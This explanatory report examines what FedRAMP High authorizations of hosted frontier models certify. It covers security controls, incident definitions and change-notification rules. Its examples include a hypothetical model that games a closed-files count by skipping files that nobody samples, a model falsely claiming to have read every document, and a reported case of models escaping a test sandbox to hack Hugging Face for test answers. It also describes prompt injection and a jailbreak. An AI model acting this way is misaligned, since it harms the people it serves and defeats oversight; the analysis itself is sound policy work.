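# What FedRAMP High Authorizations of Hosted Frontier Models Certify

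## What FedRAMP is and what a High authorization means

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government program that assesses the security of the cloud services federal agencies use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the executive branch, created it in December 2011. Congress wrote it into law in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, which placed it within the General Services Administration (GSA). Its purpose, under the OMB memo that still governs it, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), is to help agencies adopt commercial cloud services and use them securely. Many agencies can rely on one assessment instead of each examining the same service from scratch. In July 2026, FedRAMP tested whether the providers of about 660 services answer its emergency messages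 (FedRAMP, 2026).

Some of those services give agencies access to frontier models, the leading general-purpose AI models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Gemini products all hold authorizations at FedRAMP High, the program's most demanding level. The authorization means that an assessor has checked how the service surrounding the model protects the agency's information. It does not cover whether the model's answers are right or how the model responds when someone tries to trick it.

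### Who stands between the agency and the model

A claims examiner at a benefits agency might want a summary of a long medical file. The examiner signs in to an agency application, which sends the file and a written instruction to the cloud provider's service. The service checks the application's credentials, runs the text through a copy of the model on the provider's machines, and returns the output. The agency rents use of the model without ever holding a copy.

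The model developer trains the model, which shapes its knowledge and refusals. The cloud provider runs the service and is accountable to FedRAMP for it. One company can do both, as Google does with Gemini. The definitions accompanying FedRAMP's 2026 rules have entries for the agency, provider, assessor and advisor, but not for the model developer (FedRAMP, 2026), so a company that supplies a model to another company's cloud has no named role in the process.

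The independent assessor is a firm that FedRAMP recognizes as qualified to test services (usually called a "third-party assessment organization", or 3PAO, until 2026). The US Code lets FedRAMP use such firms to analyze, validate and attest to the security materials that providers submit. The provider hires and pays the firm. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) described this arrangement as a conflict of interest. FedRAMP makes the final assessment and grants the authorization. The assessment normally recurs every year.

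FedRAMP authorizes a service, and the models inside that service can change. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 models reached agencies in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, a service with a FedRAMP authorization. Weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. An agency could not have learned about the model's conduct from the service's authorization status alone.

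### What "High" measures

The word "High" comes from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote it so that agencies could sort information by the damage a security failure would do. There are three kinds of failure:

- a loss of confidentiality, the unauthorized disclosure of information;
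- a loss of integrity, its unauthorized modification or destruction;
- a loss of availability, a disruption of access to the information or the system.

For each of these, the agency estimates the harm to its operations, its assets, or individuals. It rates limited harm Low, serious harm Moderate, and "severe or catastrophic" harm High. NIST's examples of High harm include an agency losing the ability to perform one of its primary functions, a major financial loss, and deaths or life-threatening injuries.

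The result is a set of three ratings, which NIST calls a security category (SC). One of its examples is a law enforcement body with extremely sensitive case files:

SC(investigative information) = {(confidentiality, High), (integrity, Moderate), (availability, Moderate)}

Most systems hold several types of information. For each of the three objectives, the system takes the highest rating among the types it holds, which NIST calls the high water mark:

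system rating for an objective = max(ratings of all information types for that objective)

If the same body adds routine office records that rate Low on all three counts, the system is still rated High, Moderate, Moderate, because the most sensitive material determines the rating even if there is very little of it.

NIST knowingly left the danger of the software out of this calculation. In a footnote, it observed that running programs also need protection and could have their own security categories, but it set them aside "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the information alone gives a fair worst case. That assumption seems reasonable for a payroll program, since the worst the program can do is roughly the worst that can happen to payroll data. It fits a general-purpose model less well. Suppose an agency uses the same model on public web pages and on investigative files. The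 model has the same skills and flaws in both uses, but NIST's example of public web information rates no higher than Moderate, while the investigative files rate High.

A wrong answer also does not count as a loss of integrity in NIST's sense. If the model misstates a diagnosis in its summary but the medical file stays intact, nobody has modified or destroyed the record. The distinction between a model error and a security failure is harder to maintain once a model can act on its own output. If a model sends a claimant's file to an outsider, it has caused an unauthorized disclosure, which is a security failure under FIPS 199's definition regardless of why the model did it. Model behavior is therefore a data security issue only when it affects protected information or access to it.

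### An authorization is not permission to operate

In the text of the Act that FedRAMP publishes, Congress narrowly defined a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a cloud product or service has "completed a FedRAMP authorization process" or received a provisional authorization from the FedRAMP Board. The Board is a panel of federal technology leaders. The authorization process produces a package of essential information that an agency can use in deciding whether to authorize its own system.

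That later decision is the authorization to operate, or ATO. A senior agency official reviews the package, considers how the agency plans to use the service, and accepts the risk on the agency's behalf. In the claims example, the ATO would cover the agency's application, its users and its medical files, with the cloud service as one component. Two agencies can read the same package and decide differently. An agency can also use a service in a system rated higher or lower than the service itself, and FedRAMP encourages this. If the system is rated higher, OMB expects the agency to adjust its safeguards.

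The authorization still carries legal weight. Young's memo requires agencies to presume that the security assessment in the package is adequate for an ATO at or below the same level, and gives them only limited grounds for demanding more. Under the same memo, an authorization is not an endorsement of the product. An official may therefore rely on the assessor's tests of, say, account management without repeating them, but the presumption is no reason to trust the summary of the medical file.

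### Why FedRAMP changed its vocabulary

Many people still read "authorized" as permission. FedRAMP described recurring misreadings in RFC-0020, a proposal for new names that it put out for public comment. Cloud providers thought any agency could start using their service immediately. Federal employees thought they could do so without their agency's oversight. Some agency security officials assumed FedRAMP or another agency was watching over a service for them, and adopted it without reading the package.

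Many public commenters shared the same confusion, taking a High label to mean that somebody had already accepted the risk of High uses. FedRAMP responded in a notice of February 25, 2026. It explained that a baseline is the set of security requirements for a given level, and that it identifies the depth and complexity of the information a provider supplies, "not the overall security of a system". On March 6 it added that no FedRAMP certification, past or present, is a government-wide authorization to operate (ATO).

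FedRAMP introduced the new terms in its Consolidated Rules for 2026, released in late June. The rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). A FedRAMP authorization is now called a "FedRAMP Certification". Classes B, C and D replace Low, Moderate and High, and a new Class A below them is for pilot use. FedRAMP first proposed numbered levels but dropped them because the Defense Department already numbers its own. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says the change was made because far too many people, inside and outside government, believed that an authorization was a blanket acceptance of risk.

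High is therefore Class D. FedRAMP defines a class as a category of assurance that a service supplies to its federal customers, rising from "minimal assurance" at Class A to "significant assurance" at Class D. Assurance here means evidence that the provider has the expected security measures in place. A Class D provider has given its customers more of this evidence than a Class C provider has, but its defenses may or may not be stronger. FedRAMP's wording may understate the difference, because the High baseline also sets more requirements, which a provider has to meet as well as document. All of these requirements are meant to protect information and systems, so Class D is not a rating of the model.

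### Rev5 and 20x

Certifications also come in two types, Rev5 and 20x. Rev5, the older type, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog of security controls and relies mainly on documents. The provider describes how it meets each control, and the assessor tests the service against that description. In RFC-0020, FedRAMP described its own part in Rev5 as a point-in-time assessment "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". The newer type, 20x, relies mainly on measured outcomes, which providers report through Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, but existing ones will stay active until at least December 31, 2028.

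For frontier models the switch has begun below the High level. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gave the position on November 3, 2026:

| Class | Rev5 level it replaces | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (new, for pilot use) | Seven |
| B | Low | Twelve from the pilot phase, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | One in full (Perplexity, an AI search company); OpenAI's ChatGPT and about a dozen others from the pilot phase |
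| D | High | None |

Anthropic had a product in process. Gemini for Government was at Class B, although other Google services that offer Gemini hold High authorizations. This is a reason to look up the exact service rather than the model's name.

20x Class D does not yet exist, so every High authorization that covers a frontier model at the end of 2026 is a Rev5 authorization. FedRAMP plans to trial 20x at this level with at most ten providers from December 2026 to March 2027, according to its *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*. It intends Class D for work in which a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of federal data could lead to catastrophic harm, including loss of life. It expects the new Class D to give more assurance than the old one. The new indicators named in the plan concern assurance engineering, automation, availability and foreign ownership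 or influence, but not the behavior of AI models.

### Four properties of the model itself

An agency that relies on a hosted model has reason to care about four things besides the service's security. The benefits agency can serve as an example for all four.

Model behavior is what a model outputs in response to its inputs, including its errors and biases, and any actions it takes with software tools. Suppose a model summarizes a disability claimant's medical file and puts the start of the disability two years too late, so the agency wrongly denies the claimant two years of payments. This can happen even when the encryption holds and only the right people have access.

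Robustness is how well a model keeps to its intended behavior when inputs are hostile or strange. For example, a claimant might upload a letter with a hidden instruction, in white text, to describe the evidence as conclusive. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them against its user's interest. A model can summarize thousands of ordinary files well and still follow the instruction in this one, so good performance on ordinary files is weak evidence of robustness.

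Misuse safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model to do harm. They include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and setting usage policies. Access controls do not stop misuse by authorized users, such as an employee with a valid account who asks for convincing fake letters from the agency to trick claimants into giving up their bank details. Responsibility for the safeguards is split, since the developer trains the model to refuse requests, while the cloud provider or the agency may be responsible for filters and monitoring.

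Alignment properties concern whether a model pursues the aims its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Suppose the agency has a model work through a backlog of claims and counts the files it closes. The model could close difficult files without reading them, but only in batches that no supervisor samples, so spot checks would find no problem. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) describes a real case in which AI models pursued a score instead of the task. In an incident involving OpenAI, the models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to retrieve the solutions to their test.

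## What the High baseline requires, and where a model falls within it

FedRAMP (2026) publishes the minimum list of controls that a Class D provider has to address for a High authorization under Rev5. The list has 409 entries, close to the commonly quoted figure of about 410, and all of them come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls. The total includes both controls and the enhancements that extend them. For example, AC-2 is the account management control in the access control family, and AC-2(3) is an enhancement of it that deals with disabling accounts.

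The entries fall into 18 families. Access control is the largest, with 50 entries. Contingency planning, system and communications protection, and system and information integrity have 35 each. Class C (Moderate) has 322 entries, so a High provider addresses 87 more. The largest groups among those 87 concern recovering from disruptions, logging, and detecting intrusions and tampering. No entry has AI in its title.

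Many NIST controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in. CA-8, for example, requires penetration tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, but leaves open how often they happen and which components they cover. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* fills in some of the blanks. The provider must fill in the rest and record its choices in the Security Decision Record, which replaces the System Security Plan. As a result, some controls apply to a model only if the provider names the model in the blank.

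Starting January 1, 2027, new Rev5 applicants must use the current list. Providers already certified have until their first independent assessment after that date to switch, so a High package that an agency reads today may still follow the earlier list.

### A prompt's path through the service

An analyst at a benefits agency pastes a claimant's medical notes into a prompt and asks a hosted model when the disability began. The model answers 2024, although the notes give 2022. The request goes through sign-in, transit, inference, storage and logging, and the High baseline has controls for each stage.

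At sign-in, IA-2 requires the service to identify and authenticate each user individually. IA-2(1) and IA-2(2) require multi-factor authentication for administrators and ordinary users, and FedRAMP requires it to be phishing-resistant. Under IA-2(6), one factor must come from a separate device. AC-2 governs how accounts are created and removed, AC-3 enforces what each account may do, and AC-6 limits its permissions to those the job needs. If these controls work, the agency can be confident that the request came from the analyst and that the analyst was entitled to send it.

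SC-8 and SC-8(1) require encryption that keeps outsiders from reading or altering the prompt as it crosses the network. SC-7 requires the provider to monitor and control traffic at the edges of its system, and SC-7(5) requires it to block any connection it has not expressly allowed. The model therefore receives exactly the text that the analyst sent, including the correct year.

The model now computes its answer, a step called inference. SC-39 keeps running processes separate, and SC-4 prevents data left in shared memory from reaching another customer. SA-9(5) restricts where processing happens, and the stricter of FedRAMP's two settings for it requires federal customer data to stay in places under US jurisdiction. SI-7 requires checks for unauthorized changes to software, and CM-14 bars the installation of components without a verified signature. A model consists largely of weights, the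 numbers it learned in training. If the provider applies SI-7 and CM-14 to the weights too, an assessor can confirm that the model that answered is the one the provider installed. The model still produces the wrong year, even though it is unaltered and running in a permitted location.

If the service keeps the exchange, the same controls apply whether or not the model's answer is true. SC-28 and SC-28(1) require encryption in storage, CM-12 requires the provider to document where the information is stored and who can access it, SI-12 covers how long it is kept, and MP-6 covers wiping discarded media.

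The last stage is logging. AU-2 requires the provider to choose which kinds of events to record, AU-3 sets what a record contains, such as who did what and when, and AU-12 requires the system to generate the records. AU-10 calls for "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, took a given action. FedRAMP's setting for AU-10 includes sending and receiving data, so the provider should be able to prove that the analyst sent a prompt and received a reply. Under AU-6, the provider also reviews its records for "inappropriate or unusual activity", which does not include an ordinary question with a plausible answer.

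Every control on this path can work as intended and the claimant can still lose two years of payments, because none of the controls requires anyone to compare the model's answer with the notes. If the claimant appeals and someone notices the wrong date, the agency may be able to use the logs to trace it back to the model and look for other claims with the same mistake.

### Scanning and supply chains

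Other controls apply whether or not anyone is using the service. RA-5 requires the provider to scan its systems and hosted applications for vulnerabilities and fix the real ones. The scanning tools must use standard ways of listing "platforms, software flaws, and improper configurations", and RA-5(2) requires the provider to keep the list of known problems current. Such a scan is good at finding an outdated web server underneath the model, but it will not find the model's tendency to misread dates, which has no standard entry and usually no patch. SI-2 requires the provider to correct system flaws and to test updates for side effects before installing them, a process that suits software bugs better than behavior the model learned in training.

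RA-5(11) is more open-ended. It requires a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. A researcher could use the channel to report that hidden text in a document can take over the model, and the provider would then have to decide whether that counts as a vulnerability.

The supply-chain controls cover what the provider gets from other companies. SR-3 requires a process for finding and addressing weaknesses in the supply chain, SR-6 requires reviews of suppliers, and SR-8 requires agreements under which suppliers give notice when someone has compromised their products. When one company hosts another's model, the developer is a supplier, and these controls could help establish that nobody swapped the weights in transit. But FedRAMP's guidance on SR-3 focuses on hardware. It directs the provider to document custody, "including replacement devices", so that devices are intact before they enter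 the boundary.

The High baseline also does not require SR-4, the provenance control, which covers the origin and history of a system's components. NIST (2026) lists SR-4 as a candidate in an outline of security guidance for AI. Of the supply-chain controls, it probably comes closest to covering where a model's training data came from.

### What counts as a vulnerability or an incident

FedRAMP's definitions determine which problems a provider must fix and which it must report. The 2026 rules take two of these definitions from federal law, and FedRAMP tells readers to follow them precisely.

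A **vulnerability** is "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat the controls protecting a system and its information. These controls guard against unauthorized efforts to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. FedRAMP also counts misconfigurations, weak credentials, gaps in Rev5 controls, and other weaknesses in protection as vulnerabilities, whether intentional or not.

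An **incident** is an event that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies".

A **FedRAMP reportable incident** is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The definition does not include loss of availability. ExecutiveGov reported that FedRAMP's proposal for these rules moved outage notices to public status pages, so a provider need not report a day-long model outage under the federal procedure.

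The definitions do not mention hallucinations, jailbreaks or deception, so applying them takes some interpretation. The table gives what seems the most natural reading.

| Case | Vulnerability? | Incident? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states a false fact | No | No | No |
| A user jailbreaks the model to get harmful text | Usually not | Yes, if it breaks an acceptable use policy | No |
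| A prompt injection makes the model leak agency data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model deceives its user | No | Only if a policy violation or security failure comes with it | Only if it affects federal customer data |

A false fact, such as a wrong year, does not defeat a control or expose information, and, as with FIPS 199, it leaves the integrity of the medical notes intact. The result is the same if the model can write to the agency's database and enters the wrong year, 2024, in the claimant's record. The agency gave the model permission to make entries, so the change had lawful authority. The agency would call this a serious error, but it would still fall outside all three definitions.

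A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose the model declines to write the fake agency letters, and the employee gets them anyway by presenting the request as a training exercise. The safeguard the employee defeated exists to prevent harmful writing, not to protect an information system, so it is hard to call the weakness a vulnerability. That would change if the jailbreak gave access to another customer's data. It might also change if the provider had described its content filter as part of how it meets a control, because a gap in a control is a vulnerability by definition.

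The jailbreak is easier to classify as an incident, since almost any acceptable use policy would forbid the letters. But no federal customer data has leaked or changed. According to the flowchart in FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, the procedure for such an incident ends once the provider determines this. FedRAMP and the other agencies that use the model would not learn of the incident through this procedure.

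The rules work well for the prompt injection. A claimant uploads a letter with hidden instructions, and the model, which can send email, forwards another claimant's file to an outside address. The model's tendency to follow instructions in documents helped an outsider get around AC-4, which controls where information may flow, so that tendency is a vulnerability. The leak is an incident, and it is reportable because it exposed federal customer data.

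A provider's deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the likely harm to agencies, which the provider rates from 1 to 5. FedRAMP would probably regard a leak of one file as a "narrow" effect, which rates 2 and gives a Class D provider one hour to report. A leak of large amounts of one agency's data rates at least 3, which shortens the deadline to 15 minutes. An unrated incident counts as a 5. Later reports must include the root cause as the provider learns it, so agencies could find out something about the model's robustness from them. Providers with existing Rev5 certifications have a grace period for these rules until June 1, 2027.

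The reporting period starts only after the provider identifies the incident and decides it is reportable. If the email tool belongs to the agency's own application, the provider may see only a normal prompt and reply, and the agency would have to discover the leak itself.

The case is much harder to classify if the hidden text only tells the model to call the claimant's evidence conclusive. The file is intact and nothing leaks, but the examiner gets a corrupted summary. The definitions leave room to argue either way about whether the claimant has attacked the integrity of agency information. The summary is new text, not an altered record. FedRAMP defines federal customer data as what the agency or its users "upload, store, or otherwise supply" to the service, and the agency did not supply the summary. But if the examiner saves it in the service, it arguably becomes federal customer data that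 is already corrupted.

If a model tells its user that it has read all forty documents in a file when it has read only six, that is an alignment failure, possibly a grave one, but it would not normally be a security incident. The model accessed only what it was allowed to and disclosed nothing, and the security and acceptable use policies in the definition of an incident normally govern people's conduct. If the lie concealed unauthorized access, such as the use of credentials the agency had not given the model, that access would be the incident and the lie would be evidence.

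FedRAMP accounts for the unreliability of models only in the rules for its own evidence. Those rules define "deterministic telemetry" as verifiable data about the state of a system, and a note to the definition excludes the output of generative AI because it is not a factual record. A provider therefore cannot count a model's statement that the storage is encrypted as telemetry. No similar rule covers the output that an agency's staff receive from the model.

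### How far existing controls reach a model

A defender of the current baseline could reply that controls rarely name particular technologies and that several already fit a model. Of four controls that might fit, the High baseline includes SI-10 (input validation), SA-11 (developer testing) and CA-8 (penetration testing), but not SI-15 (output filtering).

SI-10 requires the provider to check the validity of inputs to the system. In NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-10 Information Input Validation*, a field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100 should reject "387" and "abc". A later part of the discussion, reproduced in West Texas A&M's *SI-10 Information Input Validation*, sounds close to the problem of prompt injection. It recommends screening inputs before they reach an interpreter so that the interpreter does not treat content as commands.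 A language model makes this error when it follows an instruction in a claimant's letter.

Input validation relies on a definition of valid input, which form fields have but prompts in ordinary English mostly lack. The sentence "treat this evidence as conclusive", for example, is grammatical, short and harmless in most letters. A provider can put a filter in front of the model to look for suspicious instructions, and could describe it under SI-10. But the provider specifies which inputs the control covers, and FedRAMP's guidance has no entry for SI-10. A provider could therefore satisfy the control's text by validating its login forms and billing fields, without screening any prompts.

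SI-15 is absent, and it is the only one of the four controls that deals with output. The text given by Open Security Architecture requires a check that output from chosen programs is "consistent with the expected content". NIST's example is an attack on a database that causes a program to return data it should not. Such a filter might well stop a model from printing a list of Social Security numbers, but it would do little about the analyst's wrong answer, because 2024 fits the expected content, which was a year.

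SA-11 requires the developer of a system to plan security assessments, carry out tests, keep evidence of the results, and correct any flaws found. The Moderate and High baselines both include two enhancements, SA-11(1) on static code analysis and SA-11(2) on threat modeling. Static analysis means examining source code without running it. It suits the software around the model, but a model's behavior comes mostly from its weights, which contain no code to inspect. Threat modeling is more promising, because a team that lists the ways someone could attack the service would have good reason to include prompt injection. In its January outline, NIST extends SA-11(2) to the model and its data sets, and assumes that the same methods apply when an outside vendor built the model.

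CA-8, which covers penetration testing, is the most flexible of the controls. It leaves open which components are tested, so the model could be a target. The High baseline, like the Moderate one, also includes CA-8(1), which calls for an independent team, and CA-8(2), which calls for red team exercises that imitate a real adversary. FedRAMP's guidance adds only that providers should treat the tests as part of vulnerability detection. A test that stayed within FedRAMP's definition of a vulnerability would probably look for data leaks but not false statements.

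The access controls give the defender another good argument, because they limit the damage a model can do without anyone having to predict its behavior. AC-6(8), which is in the High baseline but not the Moderate, prevents software from running with more privileges than the person using it. FedRAMP applies this to all software except what the provider explicitly documents. If that covers an AI agent, an agent working for a junior examiner cannot open files that the examiner cannot open, whether it misbehaves because of a hidden instruction, a misunderstanding or a bad goal. SC-7(10), also added at High, requires measures to prevent data exfiltration. For a model that acts through tools, these two controls may improve safety more than any check on its prompts.

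This shows that a provider can apply the existing controls to its model. It is much weaker evidence that every provider with a High authorization has done so, because the text can also be read more narrowly. To find out which reading its provider chose, an agency would have to check what the provider wrote for SI-10, SA-11 and CA-8 in the Security Decision Record.

### NIST's AI overlays and Cyber AI Profile

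NIST has been working on a way to settle such questions. An overlay is a tailored set of controls for a particular kind of system, with instructions on how to apply them there. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is the home of a project to write overlays for AI. It got that name on October 20, 2026, after an executive order told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Before that, it was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. (In control numbers such as SI-10, the letters still stand for System and Information Integrity.)

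The project has five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents together;
- security controls for AI developers.

Progress has been slow. When NIST published a concept paper in August 2025, it hoped to have a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026. In its January 2026 outline, it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. The project page, last updated in October, still lists only the concept paper and the outline. NIST had planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed.

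The outline uses eleven controls as examples, seven of which are already in the High baseline. For these seven, an overlay would mostly add advice on how to apply the control to a model. NIST would have organizations give AI agents and other automated services their own identities under AC-6, include models in the configurations they track under CM-2, and scan again under RA-5 after a significant change to a model. The advice goes furthest on CM-4, which covers analyzing changes before they happen. NIST notes that a minor configuration change can alter a model's behavior and make its outputs biased or less accurate, and it extends the analysis to "model behavior and overall risk".

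The other four examples would be new requirements for a High provider. One of them, SA-15(1), concerns quality metrics. NIST advises organizations to set metrics for a model, which can include acceptable levels of reliability, and normally not to deploy a model that falls short. Nothing in the current baseline comes as close to testing whether a model is good enough to use. But the organization would still choose the metrics itself, and NIST presents them mainly as benchmarks for resistance to known attacks. The outline also lists SI-15 among further candidates.

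The outline is of limited use here because it deals with predictive AI, such as forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants, and assumes a system at the Moderate level. The volume on generative AI comes later in the series, and NIST intends to revisit the Moderate assumption. The overlay for developers could eventually cover misuse safeguards, because NIST (2025) plans to connect SP 800-53 to its draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. The project as a whole remains about security, with the stated aim of protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users.

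*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) is a separate effort with a broader audience. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a set of security outcomes for organizations of any kind, to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft on December 16, 2025. The draft has three focus areas: securing AI systems (Secure), using AI for defense (Defend), and stopping attacks that use AI (Thwart). Only Secure bears directly on a hosted model.

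The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and one dispute was over whether ordinary security is enough for AI. In many places the draft had said only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) defends this position by arguing that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data. Some commenters objected that language models bring risks that standard controls don't cover, including prompt attacks, theft of weights and problems in training data. Others suggested minimum standards for areas such as provenance records and agent privileges.

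Controls in the High baseline support both sides. SC-28 protects a model's weights as well as it protects a spreadsheet, while SI-10 works far better on a form field than on a prompt. NIST proposed to replace the disputed phrase with a statement that it had identified no AI-specific considerations. It also considered telling organizations to extend their safeguards to the "output and action channels" of AI so that results stay verifiable, but preferred a version without that instruction.

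NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, as the project is now called, still had the status "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November 2026. FedRAMP requires neither the Profile nor the overlays. Its Class D list refers to SP 800-53 but names no overlay, and NIST says organizations may use as much or as little of its overlays as they like. A provider that wanted to follow the January outline could start now with the controls already in its High package, but it would have to add others, such as SA-15(1).

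## What FedRAMP's rules say about AI models

Outside the baseline, FedRAMP's texts mention AI models in a few places. The most important are the rules for changing an authorized service and the criteria for choosing which AI services to process first. The change rules affect every agency that uses a hosted model, because they determine when the agency learns that its provider has added a new model.

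### How a provider classifies a new model

The rules cover significant changes. When FedRAMP drafted them in April 2025 as RFC-0007, it took the definition from NIST: a change "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". The provider decides what kind of change it is making. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), it works through the possibilities in this order:

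1. A change of certification class, such as a move from Class C to Class D, needs a new assessment.
2. A routine recurring change, such as ordinary patching, needs no notice.
3. A transformative change needs notice before and after. It alters the service's risk profile, for example, or takes substantial new design and testing.
4. Any other significant change is an adaptive change, which needs notice only afterwards.

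FedRAMP expects most changes that don't happen regularly to be adaptive. One of its examples is adding a model to an already approved AI service, as long as this does not expose federal customer data to new services. A new AI capability is transformative if it affects the data in a different way, and FedRAMP gives the examples of connecting a new third-party service and training on the data.

If the benefits agency's provider already offers one model and installs a second on the same machines, with the same sign-in, encryption and storage for the claimants' files, the change is adaptive. The change would be transformative if the provider began sending the files to the model developer's servers or training on them. In both cases, the classification does not depend on how the new model answers.

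An update that changes a model but keeps its name is harder to classify. Routine changes include deploying code with "normal fixes and improvements", and replacing a faulty component with a better version of the same thing "running in the exact same way". A provider that retrained a model to refuse fewer requests might call this a normal improvement, and the agency would get no formal notice. A stricter reader would object that a retrained model does not run in the exact same way, and FedRAMP has no example that settles the question.

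### What agencies learn, and when

Deadlines before a change count from its start, and deadlines after it count from its finish. The table assumes the provider does everything on one launch day, Monday, April 5, 2027.

| Business days from launch | Date | New model in an approved service (adaptive) | New AI capability that affects data differently (transformative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 before | February 22 | | Initial plans due, with likely security impacts |
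| 10 before | March 22 | | Final plans due |
| Launch | April 5 | Model goes live | Capability goes live |
| 5 after | April 12 | | Notice of completion due |
| 10 after | April 19 | First and only notice due | |
| 30 after | May 17 | | Updated user guides and similar documents due |

For a transformative change, the provider also reports within five business days of finishing its checks, and includes any new risks and any security assessment report. FedRAMP sets no deadline for the checks. In an emergency, a provider can make either kind of change first and send the paperwork afterwards.

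Every notice has to explain how the provider classified the change, the reason for it, and how it affects customers. The notice also includes a business or security impact analysis and the name of the person who approved the change. For an adaptive change, the provider adds a summary of any new risks or vulnerabilities. FedRAMP does not ask for test results on the model's accuracy or refusals. Providers may include anything else they consider relevant, so a provider could attach the developer's own evaluations.

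An adaptive change does not require review by an outside assessor. For a transformative change, the provider "should" bring in an assessor beforehand if human validation is necessary. The April 2025 draft barred providers from making a transformative change until their assessor agreed, and encouraged them to opt agencies out of such changes automatically where possible. The 2026 rules include neither provision. They do require providers to keep records of how they classified each change and show them to FedRAMP on request, so FedRAMP could discover a bad classification later.

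### The approval process the new rules replace

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a page it now keeps only for reference, describes the older process. It uses the same categories and the same two AI examples, but an agency's authorizing official, the person who signs its ATO, had to approve adaptive changes as well as transformative ones. Adding a model went roughly like this:

1. The provider met the official and presented an analysis of the security impact.
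2. The provider wrote a Significant Change Request, and its assessor wrote a plan for testing the change.
3. The official reviewed both documents and approved the change.
4. The provider made the change, and the assessor tested it and reported the results.
5. The official accepted the result, or the provider had to fix the problems or undo the change.

For a small adaptive change, the official could accept a letter from the assessor in place of the test plan and report. Providers had to ask for approval 30 days in advance, according to National Law Review (2025).

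Under the old process, an agency's official assessed whether a change had harmed the system's security. Neither that process nor the new rules require anyone to test the quality of a new model's answers. But agencies used to have time to test them before launch, and their officials could reject the change, while the new rules allow neither.

FedRAMP explained the switch in RFC-0007, where it called the old process a "devastating bottleneck" that delayed new features, raised costs, and encouraged providers to run separate versions of their services for government. It also argued that the process made services less secure by obstructing improvements, and that no single agency should be able to block an improvement that other agencies might use. OMB had already called for a similar change in Young's memo, which asked for a process that lets providers update their services without advance government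 approval while the government keeps the visibility it needs. FedRAMP reproduced that passage in *Significant Change Notifications*, an earlier version of the rules for 20x.

Rev5 providers, which include every provider with a High authorization, have been able to choose the new process since early 2026. At first, FedRAMP's *Rev5 Balance Improvement Releases* required a provider to get the agreement of all its active agency customers. The 2026 rules made adoption optional from July 4, 2026. Adoption becomes mandatory with the rest of those rules in January 2027, though providers with existing Rev5 certifications have until June 1, 2027. Until then, two agencies using different High services could be under different processes, and each would have to ask its provider which one applied.

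Amazon appears to have switched to Significant Change Notifications. AWS's *Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* describes them as part of how AWS maintains its certification and tells agency customers how to request them. Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have published a similar statement. FedRAMP wanted a majority of Rev5 providers to adopt the process by the end of 2026 (*Delivering Significant Change*, 2026), so either company may well have done so without announcing it.

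### Can a very different model count as a modest change?

Suppose the benefits agency's old model leaves the date blank when a medical file is unclear, and the new one guesses. The new model runs on the same machines behind the same access controls, and no new service receives the files. Adding it would be an adaptive change, going by FedRAMP's example. If the agency's application always uses the newest model and summarizes 300 files a day, the agency could have 3,000 summaries from the new model before the notice is due. The notice might not mention the guessing, because a wrong date is not a security risk.

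That is the worst case. An application that names a specific model in its requests would keep using the old model while both were available, and the agency could compare the two before switching.

Providers also can't treat every new model as an adaptive change, because FedRAMP describes adaptive changes as ones that do not bring "significant new security risks". If the new model can send email and follows hidden instructions more often than the old one did, claimants' files are in more danger than before. A careful provider would compare the two models' resistance to prompt injection before choosing a category. FedRAMP doesn't require that comparison, though, and a provider that relied on the example alone could easily skip it.

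Adaptive changes call for "verification of existing functionality" afterwards, which is another possible safeguard. For a replacement database, this presumably means checking that searches still return the right records. The equivalent for a model would be to run a set of old medical files through both versions and compare the dates. But FedRAMP sets no standard for this check, and a provider could reasonably think it was enough to confirm that the service still returned answers.

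The examples are also only tips. In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP warned that its examples were for discussion and must not become a checklist. It added the AI examples after that draft. A provider could ignore the examples and announce a very different model in advance, but it has little reason to, because the transformative category requires a wait of at least 30 business days.

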